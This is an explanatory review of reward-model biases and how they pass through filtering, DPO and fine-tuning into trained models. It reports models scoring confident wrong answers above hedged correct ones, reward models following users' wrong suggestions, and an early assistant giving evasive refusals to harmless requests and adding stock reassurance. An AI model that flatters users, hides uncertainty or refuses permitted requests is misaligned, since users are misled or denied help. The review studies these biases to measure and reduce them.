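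Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Disagreement was lowest for structure, at roughly 15%, and above 50% for jargon and vagueness. The reward models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, but still disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of flattery pairs, so similar overall rates don't imply agreement on individual pairs.

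The paper also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. Their choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

Some of the disagreement comes from the human labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. The score for length was 71.9%, so only about 16% of the votes were unanimous. Random voting would give between 14% and 25%, depending on how often people chose "tie". A reward model could hardly match such labels pair by pair. The overall human preference for shorter versions is more reliable. People preferred the longer version in 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority (33.7%), which is unlikely to be due to chance. For length, the gap between 60.1% and 33.7% is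 therefore better evidence of bias than the disagreement rate.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with the choices. A correlation of +1 would mean that the version with more of the feature always won, and −1 that it always lost. Across the five features, the average was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. So when nothing else changed, people on average mildly disliked these features, while the reward models favored versions with more of them. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's, but this difference in strength matters less than the difference in direction.

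### Length in newer reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the top scorer on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. To avoid relying on human taste, it used grade-school math problems, where a solution is either right or wrong. A language model wrote a correct solution of about 171 words and an incorrect one of about 184 words, then expanded the correct solution to about 477 words. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after the expansion.

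| Reward model | Correct solution at normal length wins | Expanded correct solution wins |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length. It usually chose the correct solution when that one was much longer, which looks like a preference for length. The four newer models did the opposite. Their developers had curated the training data to reduce the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can over-correct.

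A 477-word solution to a school problem is arguably worse than a 171-word one, so a lower score may be fair. Fein and colleagues accept this and require only that padding not make a correct solution lose to an incorrect one. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, the share of correct solutions that lost rose from 19% to 44%. Some of the increase may be due to mistakes introduced by the rewriter, a model with 8 billion parameters that was instructed to add explanation and context.

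The newer models don't penalize length everywhere. Fein and colleagues also had a small language model write 64 answers to each of 512 open-ended prompts, then measured the correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt, which is close to the situation in a filter. The correlation was +0.17 for DeBERTa, between +0.07 and +0.13 for the three Skywork models, and −0.06 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, so three of the four newer models mildly favored longer answers. In the same test on math problems, the correlations for the newer models were all within 0.03 of zero, so the penalty in the table may apply mainly to solutions padded to nearly three times their normal length.

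Correlations of this size have a modest effect on selection. In the earlier 200-token example, choosing the best of 16 revisions would add about 14 tokens with Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation of 0.13 and remove about 6 with AllenAI-Llama-8B's. Pooling the answers to all the open-ended prompts would have exaggerated the link with length. The average absolute correlation across the five reward models was 0.32 with pooling and 0.10 within prompts.

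Reward models can still do badly when style conflicts with human choices. Liu and colleagues tested five reward models on pairs from a large set of user votes, using only pairs where people had chosen the shorter answer and that answer had no more formatting than the other. The models agreed with people on only 20% to 51% of these pairs. One of the five, a Skywork model from the same series as three of the models that penalized padding in math, agreed on 23%. The answers also differ in content, so these are not matched pairs. The selection also makes the results look worse than they would on ordinary data, because even a reward model with exactly the average user's taste for long answers would do poorly on a set made up of the exceptions.

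Liu and colleagues also used RM-Bench, whose hard level pairs a plain correct answer with a more elaborately presented incorrect one. The same five reward models chose the correct answer 45% to 60% of the time. The voters' taste cannot explain these failures, because each pair has a known correct answer.

### Preferences for particular models' styles

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favor text that resembles the writing of a particular language model. They took 4,800 answers to real user prompts, written by 24 models, and calculated how probable each answer was under each of ten language models, adjusting for length. They then subtracted the median of the other nine models' values from each model's value, so that an answer scored high for a model only if it was unusually probable under that model compared with the others. They correlated the results with the reward models'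 scores.

The correlations were weak on average, with a mean size of 0.08 to 0.12 for each reward model, but some were larger. All five reward models favored text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Skywork-Llama-8B had a correlation of −0.21 for the style of Llama 2 7B, an older model. Fein and colleagues treat these results as evidence that style contaminates rewards, and warn that a reward model might overrate a language model whose style it favors.

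The results could also partly reflect quality, because the researchers didn't hold the content of the answers fixed, and answers that look typical of a capable model may be better. All five reward models had negative correlations for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model from the same family as the favored one, which fits a difference in quality better than a preference for the family's style. A matched-pair test could separate the two explanations by having one model restate another's answer without changing the content. The distinction matters to a developer who mixes revisions from several models, because a filter that prefers one model's style regardless of quality would keep too many of that model's revisions.

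### Length imbalance in preference data

The comparisons used to train reward models already lean toward long answers. Zhang and colleagues counted the words in the chosen and rejected answers of four datasets:

| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-Preference | Mixed sources | 167 words | 140 words |
| LMSYS-Arena | People | 192 words | 160 words |
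| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 words | 239 words |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, rating several qualities | 198 words | 175 words |

Chosen answers were 13% to 36% longer on average than rejected ones. GPT-4's judgments produced both the largest and the smallest difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the imbalance is smaller in UltraFeedback because GPT-4 rated qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness separately, rather than giving one overall verdict. They found similar imbalances for other patterns, and the reward models' preferences often matched those in their training data. They also deliberately produced such preferences by adding biased pairs to the training data.

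Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models. In the models' training data, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured. When only one answer used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, but people in the controlled test picked the jargon version in only 20.9% of pairs. A likely reason for the gap is that, in ordinary data, answers with jargon also tend to be knowledgeable.

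A slight length imbalance in the training data can give a reward model a strong preference for longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that always guessing the longer answer would be right only slightly more than half the time in their three datasets. Yet the scores from reward models trained on those datasets correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. Length is easy for a model to detect, and it may be the most useful clue when two answers are otherwise hard to tell apart.

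To check the cause, Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on questions answered with the help of web search, and from 0.55 to −0.09 on technical questions. On the web-search questions, the reward model's accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it had apparently learned little besides length. On the third dataset, where a program had generated the preferences, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Imbalance is a major cause, but not the only one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) also supports the role of imbalance. Retraining a reward model with less weight on pairs with a longer chosen answer, and more on pairs with a longer rejected one, improved its accuracy on the hard level of RM-Bench.

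### How much of the preference is legitimate

People often like long, well-organized answers, so a reward model trained on their choices should favor such answers too. This argument largely holds for structure, since both the reward models and the people in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* preferred structured answers by a wide margin. If a developer reduced a reward model's win rate for structured answers to 50%, its preferences would match those of its users less closely.

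The objection is only partly right about length. Singhal and colleagues accept that rewarding length can be legitimate when it brings more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two methods of suppressing length lowered a reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators prefer the longer answer. But when a rewriter lengthened answers without being asked to add anything useful, people usually preferred the shorter version, while reward models usually scored the longer one higher. People seem to value the information that length often brings, but the reward models also gave credit for length itself.

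Human choices are also an imperfect standard. A hurried reader may pick the answer that looks more thorough, and Zhang and colleagues count people among the judges with formatting biases. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, encountered this problem when they trained reward models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of forum answers, ranked by users' votes. With more training, the models became more neutral about style and better at spotting deliberately flawed answers. They did not steadily improve on tests based on the subjective choices of people or AI judges, which the researchers attribute partly to a preference for style in some of those tests. Whether the models' growing neutrality about style was a flaw or an improvement depends on whether that preference is legitimate.

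Fein and colleagues avoided this dispute by fixing which answer is correct, but that works only for questions with checkable answers. For other questions, how a reward model's preferences compare with people's depends on the prompts. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested structure on single-sentence questions, many of which suit a list. People might like lists much less in other kinds of writing, so a reward model that matches their preferences on short questions could still be badly biased in those other kinds.

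## Controlled tests for confident tone, flattery and refusal

Deleting the bold text from an answer doesn't change whether it is correct. Hedges are harder to judge, because "I'm not sure" makes a right answer worse but a wrong answer better. Similarly, agreeing with users is fine when they are right, and refusing is fine when the request is dangerous. Researchers can therefore learn little from a matched pair that differs only in the hedge, the agreement or the refusal until they have established whether the answer is correct or the request is safe. They also need to test both right and wrong answers, and both safe and dangerous requests. For example, a reward model is biased toward confidence if it scores the confident version higher whether or not the answer is right, and a test that used only right answers would not reveal this.

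### Answers with a stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added confidence ratings to answers from RewardBench, a benchmark introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). Each RewardBench item has a prompt, a better answer, called chosen, and a worse one, called rejected. Leng and colleagues placed an instruction before the prompt that asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 10, then added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the end of the answers. High ratings were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low ratings ran from 0 to 3.

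| Comparison | What a well-calibrated scorer would prefer | What the tested scorers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen against rejected, no ratings | Chosen | Chosen, in most pairs |
| Chosen answer, high against low rating | High | High |
| Rejected answer, high against low rating | Low | High |
| Chosen with a low rating against rejected with a high one | Chosen | Rejected, much more often than without ratings |

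The main results come from ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model also used in the formatting tests, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a chat model whose probabilities serve as scores. The other scorers Leng and colleagues tested were biased in the same direction, to varying degrees.

The third row of the table is the evidence of bias, but its weakness is that a rejected answer is only the worse of two and may still be good. In the paper's example, a user asks how to detail a car, and the rejected answer sensibly covers washing, vacuuming, polishing and waxing. That answer deserves more than 2 out of 10, so a reward model that prefers a higher rating there has made no mistake. The preference for high ratings also weakened when Leng and colleagues removed the instruction that asked for ratings. Few revisions in an ordinary pipeline end with a number, so this test shows that the tendency exists but gives little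 evidence of how strong it would be in normal prose.

Leng and colleagues also trained models against these scores, using reinforcement learning rather than filtering. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the confidence a model states and the share of its answers that are right. For Llama 3 8B, their figures show a lower error after ordinary training in 9 of 12 tests, mostly because the model got more answers right, although they describe ordinary training as making calibration worse. When a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a rating, which gave the reward model ratings to score, the error was higher than the starting model's in 9 of the 12 tests.

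On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the model's average stated confidence for direct answers works out to about 93% before training, 94% after ordinary training and nearly 100% after training with requests for ratings, while accuracy stayed between 72% and 77%. These confidence figures are the sum of accuracy and calibration error, which equals average stated confidence if the model is overconfident throughout. The changes for a second model, Mistral 7B, were smaller and went in both directions. It seems that the reward model's bias toward high ratings reached the trained model mainly when the answers contained ratings to reward. Similarly, a filter that favors confidence can't select for it when all the revisions of an answer sound equally sure.

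### Hedged answers to questions with known solutions

Fein and colleagues avoided the problem of rejected answers that are actually good by using questions with known solutions. The questions came from four collections, including school math and MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". A reward model that can do the task should rank the plain correct answer first, followed by the hedged correct answer, the hedged wrong answer and the plain wrong answer.

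The table gives simple averages over the four collections. An ideal reward model would score 100% in the first two columns. The last column is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the correct answer is hedged and the wrong one isn't.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong answer | Accuracy lost to the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
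| DeBERTa (2023) | 34% | 40% | 9 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 31 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 23 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27 points |

The newer reward models penalize hedges more than the old one does, although they are much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Skywork-Llama-8B, the top model on RewardBench 2 at the time, scores a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one more often than the reverse. A filter built on that model would often keep the confident wrong answer when choosing between two short revisions.

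Only a small part of this result arises because the reward model mistakes wrong answers for right ones and so can't reward doubt about them. Without hedges, Skywork-Llama-8B scores the correct answer above the wrong one about 73% of the time, so it makes this mistake in roughly a quarter of cases. Yet it scored the plain version of a wrong answer above the hedged version in about 95%. Fein and colleagues also split the questions by whether the model had ranked the two plain answers correctly, and the results were almost the same for both groups. On MMLU, it scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when its ranking had been correct and 98.6% when it hadn't.

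The one clear exception is AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options. It preferred the plain correct answer in 85% of cases when it had ranked the answers correctly and in only 24% when it hadn't. It also scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 63% of the time. On school math it did so only 6% of the time, so a developer who tested it only on factual questions would overestimate how well it handles doubt.

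These results cover only one stock phrase in front of a one-line answer. "I'm not entirely sure" expresses only doubt, whereas "it depends on whether the rash has spread" identifies the fact that would settle the matter. Reward models may score the second kind of hedge higher, and a good reviser would write it more often, but Fein and colleagues didn't test it.

They repeated a version of the test with stated confidence, using the words low, medium and high because some models favored certain numbers. They then correlated the level each reward model preferred with whether it had picked the correct answer. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 0.07 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and zero for DeBERTa. Skywork-Llama-8B had the highest correlation, although it almost always preferred the unhedged wrong answer in the other test. The two results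 are compatible because the correlation measures whether the preferred level is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, which can be true even if the level is too high for both.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

To test whether a reward model favors answers that agree with the user, Fein and colleagues added a sentence such as "I think the answer is X" to the question, where X was sometimes correct and sometimes wrong. They kept only questions on which the model gave the correct answer the highest score without this sentence. If the model then scored the user's wrong answer highest, its ranking had changed after the opinion was added.

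| Reward model | Follows a wrong suggestion | Follows a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

The second column is needed to interpret the first. DeBERTa accepted wrong suggestions as often as correct ones, so its agreement did not indicate whether a suggestion was correct. AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted nearly every correct suggestion, but also more than half of the wrong ones. Skywork-Qwen-8B was the best at distinguishing correct suggestions from wrong ones, but it still accepted about one wrong suggestion in four.

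A user's opinion is some evidence about the answer, and an uncertain human judge would also give it some weight. Some of the reward models' correct first choices were also lucky. Most of the questions had four options, so a scorer that guessed would pass the initial check on a quarter of those, and switching away from a lucky guess doesn't show that the user's suggestion overrode a correct judgment. This matters most for DeBERTa, which was close to guessing on these questions. Guessing is a weaker explanation for the other models' results, but it may help explain why the subject made such a difference. Skywork-Llama-8B followed 51% of wrong suggestions in school math and 12% on PlausibleQA. In the math questions, the reward model was given only a final number, which is hard to check without solving the problem. Revisions that show their working would give it more to check.

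The reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* showed no excess preference for compliments, but praise is a different feature from agreement, so the models may still favor answers that accept a user's mistaken belief. Agreement of this kind is probably the greater concern for a filter, because a word search can easily find compliments in the kept set, while a revision that accepts a false premise without correcting it looks like any other answer.

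### Evasive answers in early preference data

Before *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic had used human comparisons to train an assistant to be both helpful and harmless. Bai and colleagues report that this assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. They trace this bias toward refusals to the crowdworkers who made the comparisons and rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests.

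The workers had followed their instructions, which were to choose the more harmless of two answers, and a refusal such as "I can't answer that" is hard to beat on harmlessness. Bai and colleagues think the reward models they trained on these comparisons probably rewarded evasiveness as well. For the evaluations in *Constitutional AI*, they instead told workers to prefer the more thoughtful and open answer when both were equally harmless. They believe this change raised the harmlessness scores of models trained only to be helpful and lowered those of the more evasive models. A reward model's preference for refusals can therefore depend on one sentence in the workers' instructions.

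Empty phrases still appeared when people no longer made the comparisons. In the reinforcement learning stage of *Constitutional AI*, a language model replaced crowdworkers as the judge of which answer was more harmless. When this training went on too long, the models became harsh toward users or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers to hostile prompts. Such reassurance is harmless in any context, so judging answers on harmlessness gives no reason to mark it down. Reinforcement learning keeps pushing a model toward whatever scores well, and a single round of filtering would push it less.

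### Separating caution from evasion

If a test contains only dangerous requests, a reward model that always favors refusals gets the same perfect score as one that favors them only when they are warranted. Lambert and colleagues therefore included two opposite sets of pairs in RewardBench, both adapted from a test called XSTest. In 154 pairs, a model should refuse the request, and the refusal is the chosen answer. The other 250 pairs have harmless requests containing a word that might trigger a refusal, and the chosen answer is the helpful one.

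Lambert and colleagues report accuracy on each set. The table converts these figures to the share of pairs in which the refusal scored higher. That share should be 100% for the first set and 0% for the second.

| Scorer | Type | Refusal wins on requests to refuse | Refusal wins on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 100% | 12.8% |
| Starling-RM-34B | Reward model | 97.4% | 6.4% |
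| UltraRM-13B | Reward model | 66.2% | 5.2% |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | Scores from a chat model's probabilities | 91.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | Scores from a chat model's probabilities | 80.5% | 58.4% |

ArmoRM and Starling favored refusing harmful requests without favoring many needless refusals. Qwen scored the refusal higher for more than half of the harmless requests, yet it was worse than ArmoRM at identifying requests that should be refused. UltraRM rarely favored a needless refusal, but on two further sets of dangerous and offensive requests it scored the harmful answer higher about 80% of the time. Both scorers in this table that lean toward refusal are chat models that developers would seldom use as a filter, so the table is better evidence that this bias can occur than that it was common among trained reward models.

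These differences disappear in an average over all the safety pairs. StableLM and Tulu-2-DPO-70B had similar safety averages, 82.6 and 83.9, but StableLM preferred the refusal on 43.2% of harmless requests and Tulu on only 9.6%. All the scores in the table date from 2024, but overall scores for newer models and benchmarks have the same limitation. Fein and colleagues report that Skywork-Llama-8B has an overall accuracy of 89.4% on RewardBench 2, but it's impossible to tell from that figure whether its errors lean toward refusing or complying.

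In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found a further complication in RewardBench 2 by using an automated search for surface patterns. A language model proposes patterns as short pieces of code that return true or false for any text. Statistical tests then keep the patterns that occur with one label much more often than expected by chance, first in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. In the safety portion of RewardBench 2, the strongest pattern was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. If answers without such an apology had a 50% chance of being preferred, answers with one would have a chance of more than 99%. The length pattern in another portion of the benchmark had an odds ratio of only 2.

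Ravuru and Srivastava present this as recovering a known reward-model bias, but they ran the search on the benchmark's labels and tested no reward model. Refusals should win in a set of dangerous requests. A model may also barely rely on words that are strongly associated with a label. In their own work on movie reviews, words such as "terrible" went with negative labels, but editing them out hardly changed the predictions of the classifier they tested. They didn't try such edits on RewardBench 2.

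The finding still matters for anyone who chooses a filter by its benchmark score. A reward model that rewarded "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" regardless of the request would score well on many of these safety items. Detecting this bias requires harmless requests for which the refusal is labeled the worse response.

### A harmless question with an alarming word

Suppose a user asks, "How do I kill the mold on my bathroom ceiling?" The reviser writes three revisions. The first explains how to apply a mold remover, air the room and avoid mixing bleach with other cleaners. The second gives the same advice more briefly and adds that the right treatment depends on how far the mold has spread. The third is a polite apology that declines to help kill anything. The scores below are invented, and the pass mark is 1.5.

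| Revision | Neutral reward model | Adds 2.1 to refusals | Adds 2.1 to refusals and takes 0.5 from hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Hedged answer | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Polite refusal | −0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

With the neutral reward model, the filter keeps the full answer and the hedged one. With the refusal-leaning model, it keeps those two and the refusal. Adding the penalty for hedges removes the hedged answer, which told the user what the treatment depends on, and leaves the full answer and the refusal. Because fine-tuning ignores the scores, a model that copied the kept set perfectly would refuse this question a third of the time in the second case and half the time in the third.

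If the developer kept only the highest-scoring revision, the full answer would win in every column. The apology would outscore it only if the bonus for refusals exceeded 2.5. A moderate bias toward refusals can therefore put refusals into the training data when the developer keeps every revision that reaches a pass mark, but have no visible effect under best-of-n, at least on prompts where the reviser has also written a good answer.

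The RewardBench figures allow a rough estimate for real scorers. Suppose each harmless request with alarming words has one helpful revision and one refusal, both similar to the benchmark's pairs, and the filter keeps whichever scores higher. The kept answer would be a refusal for about 13% of requests with ArmoRM, 43% with StableLM and 58% with Qwen. Refusals make up half of the pool before filtering, so only Qwen would increase their share, while ArmoRM would remove most of them.

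## One round of selection and training: how far a bias carries over

Zhang and colleagues followed two preferences, for lists and for bold text, from the reward model to the answers it selected and then to a model trained on those answers. Matched-pair tests can't show how far a preference shifts the selection, or whether the trained model acquires it. The researchers created the bias themselves, so they could compare the biased reward models with one trained without it.

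### A bias added on purpose

Zhang and colleagues began with 71,600 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback and deleted the samples containing the patterns under study. They then added a few matched pairs in which the version with the pattern was marked as preferred. They trained a reward model on each mixture, starting from Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and measured its win rates on the same matched pairs they had used to test existing reward models.

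| Share of matched pairs added | Win rate for bold (bold pairs added) | Win rate for lists (list pairs added) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | Not reported | 79.5% |

If the percentages refer to the original 71,600 pairs, 0.7% is about 500 pairs. The first hundred list pairs produced most of the preference for lists, while the preference for bold grew mainly between 250 and 500 pairs.

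These pairs are unusually effective training examples because the pattern is the only difference that could explain why one answer was preferred. In ordinary comparisons, an answer with a list usually differs from the other answer in other ways too, so a few hundred of them would probably train the preference less effectively. The added pairs are also of the same kind as the test pairs, so the table doesn't show how much lists affect the reward model's choice between answers that differ in content.

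### What the biased reward models select

Zhang and colleagues used best-of-n selection to test directly how far a reward model's bias carries over. They had Llama-3-8B-it write n answers to each of 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a standard set of instructions, and 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Four reward models each picked a top answer for every prompt. One was trained with no added pairs, one with 1.4% list pairs, one with 1.4% bold pairs, and one with both (0.7% bold and 1.4% lists).

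With the last of these, the share of selected answers containing bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Selection, without any training, therefore raised the shares by about 9 and 7 percentage points, multiplying the odds of bold text by 1.44 and the odds of lists by 1.36. The paper's text gives only these end points, without the values of n, so they can't be checked against the formulas for best-of-n.

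Those shifts are small for a reward model that preferred the bold version in 83% of matched pairs and the list version in 80%. If each answer independently had a 57.1% chance of containing a list, and the reward model always ranked answers with lists above those without, the best of only four answers would contain a list 97% of the time. The real figure is much lower, likely because the bonus for a list is small compared with other differences in score between answers, or because many prompts produce lists every time or never, so selection can't change the result. A matched-pair win rate doesn't measure the size of the bonus or how often answers to the same prompt differ in whether they contain a list.

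Selection also increased both patterns when the reward model had been trained without the added pairs, even though that model's win rate for lists was only 51%. Perhaps answers with lists tend to be more thorough, and the reward model scored them higher for that reason. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that how much a reward relies on a feature depends on the answers used to measure it as well as on the reward itself. Only the extra increase with the biased reward models can be attributed to the added pairs. Zhang and colleagues report that biased training data typically led to a larger increase, but their text gives no figures for the unbiased comparison.

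### Training on better and worse answers

Zhang and colleagues next used the reward models' choices for training. Their method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. For each pair it lowers

log(1 + exp(−βm)), where m = log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − log[π(l)/π₀(l)]

Here w is the better answer and l is the worse one. π is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, π₀ is its probability under the starting model, and β is a constant. The margin m grows when the better answer becomes more likely, or the worse one less likely, relative to the starting model.

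Ideal supervised fine-tuning stops once the model matches its data, but DPO can go well past that point. Suppose the starting model uses lists in 40% of its answers, and lists appear in 45% of the better answers and 35% of the worse ones. Ideal supervised fine-tuning on the better answers would end at 45%. If the two answers in each pair are otherwise unrelated, pairs where only the better answer has a list are 1.52 times as common as pairs where only the worse one does. If the model can learn nothing else from the pairs, the DPO loss is lowest when βm = log 1.52, where m is the increase in the log odds of a list. With β = 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues used, m is about 4.2, which multiplies the odds of a list by about 66 and puts lists in 98% of answers.

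Real training stops long before that point, and the model also learns about content from real pairs. The calculation still explains why one round of DPO can make a feature much more common than it is in the better answers, while one round of ideal supervised fine-tuning cannot.

In their first DPO experiment, Zhang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-it write five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, then trained it on the best and worst answers to each prompt. Both patterns became more common with all four reward models, including the one without added pairs. Bold text increased more with the reward model trained on extra bold pairs.

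A second experiment started from Llama-3-8B-SFT, a model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. It focused on the reward model biased toward both lists and bold text. After one offline round of DPO on about 60,000 prompts, the share of answers with lists rose from 27% to 44.8%, and the share with bold text rose from 0.37% to 4.2%.

The figures for bold hint at amplification in the strict sense, meaning that the trained model used bold more often than its training data did. Picking the best of five answers can make any kind of answer at most five times as common. If the starting model used bold as rarely on the training prompts as on the test prompts, at most 1.9% of the better answers could have contained bold, yet the trained model used it in 4.2% of its own. However, the starting rate is uncertain. The percentages match counts of 3 and 34 among AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, and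 with only three cases the true starting rate could easily be 1%, which would raise the maximum to 5%. The same argument can't show amplification for lists, because five times their starting rate of 27% is more than 100%.

The answers also improved, and the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.2% to 21.4%. Some of the extra lists may have come with this improvement rather than from the reward model's bias. The paper's table of results has no matching row for an unbiased reward model, which would help separate the two effects.

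### Length after selection and after DPO

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) used the same reward models for selection and for training in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, so the two can be compared. For each of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, they trained an ordinary reward model and three versions corrected for length: one with a penalty per token, one called ODIN that scores length and quality separately, and their own, FiMi-RM. For best-of-n selection, each reward model picked the best of eight answers. For DPO training, it relabeled which answer was better in each of 8,000 existing pairs. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens on AlpacaEval.

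| Reward model | Qwen, best of 8 | Qwen, after DPO | Gemma, best of 8 | Gemma, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 148 | 254 | 179 | 267 |
| Length penalty | 144 | 227 | 158 | 250 |
| ODIN | 115 | 244 | 168 | 214 |
| FiMi-RM | 125 | 174 | 123 | 189 |

The paper doesn't report the average length of a randomly chosen answer, so how much selection changed answer length is unknown, but the reward models can be compared with each other. On Qwen, the ordinary reward model selected answers 23 tokens longer than FiMi-RM did, and on Gemma, 56 tokens longer. These gaps come entirely from the scores, because all four reward models chose among answers from the same language model.

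After DPO, the gap in answer length between the ordinary reward model and FiMi-RM was 80 tokens on Qwen and 78 on Gemma. Every DPO-trained model also wrote answers 46 to 129 tokens longer than those the same reward model had selected. The longer answers weren't better. When GPT-4 compared answers with the starting model's, using the ordinary reward model on Qwen, it preferred the best-of-8 answers 74% of the time and the DPO-trained model's answers only 62% of the time.

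The length of the selected answers also poorly predicted the length of the trained model's answers. On Qwen, ODIN selected the shortest answers, at 115 tokens, but the model trained with its labels wrote answers of 244 tokens, close to the 254 with the ordinary reward model's labels. This may be partly because best-of-n chose among the model's own outputs, while DPO used pairs already in the dataset, where a reward model's preference for length might be stronger or weaker. In a filtered-revision pipeline, the developer trains on the selected answers themselves, so their length should be closer to that of the trained model's answers than it was here.

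*RRM* (2024), which describes another way of correcting reward models, found an effect in the same direction. On AlpacaEval prompts, models trained or steered with an ordinary reward model wrote longer answers than those trained or steered with the corrected one.

### Supervised fine-tuning on long or high-scoring answers

The DPO results may overstate how far a bias carries over when a developer discards the rejected answers and fine-tunes on the rest. The best evidence on supervised fine-tuning comes from experiments that selected training data directly by length. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models from 2023 on the 1,000 examples with the longest answers in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with model-written answers. They compared this with fine-tuning on all of Alpaca, on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5-Turbo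 had scored highest, and on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that people had written or picked by hand. The table shows the average length of the models' answers on AlpacaEval, in characters.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 586 | 450 | 556 |
| 1,000 highest-scored answers | 745 | 502 | 540 |
| 1,000 longest answers | 1,810 | 937 | 1,104 |
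| 1,000 longest answers, rewritten | 1,732 | 1,170 | 1,646 |
| LIMA | 1,360 | 1,197 | 1,097 |

Selecting for length clearly carried over. Compared with training on the whole pool, training on the longest answers added 1,224 characters with Llama-2-7B, 487 with Mistral and 548 with Llama-2-13B. The training data were the same for all three models, so the amount that carries over depends heavily on the model. Part of the large figure for Llama-2-7B comes from answers that ran on until they hit the length limit. Doubling the limit raised the average from 1,810 to 2,290 characters, so the original limit must have cut some answers off.

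Training on longer examples didn't always produce longer answers. LIMA's examples are more than twice as long as the 1,000 longest from Alpaca, yet the models trained on LIMA wrote shorter answers in one case, longer ones in another and almost equally long ones in the third. The mix of prompts may explain this. Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran a similar experiment and found that "write", "generate", "create" and "compose" were the main verbs in about 70% of the instructions with the longest answers. A model trained on such data can learn that stories and essays are long without learning to pad a reply to a factual question. Keeping the longest answers across a whole dataset selects prompts as well as answers, as a single pass mark does. A reward model that picks the longest of several revisions for each prompt would leave the prompts unchanged, so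 the model trained on its picks would be more likely to learn to write at length in general.

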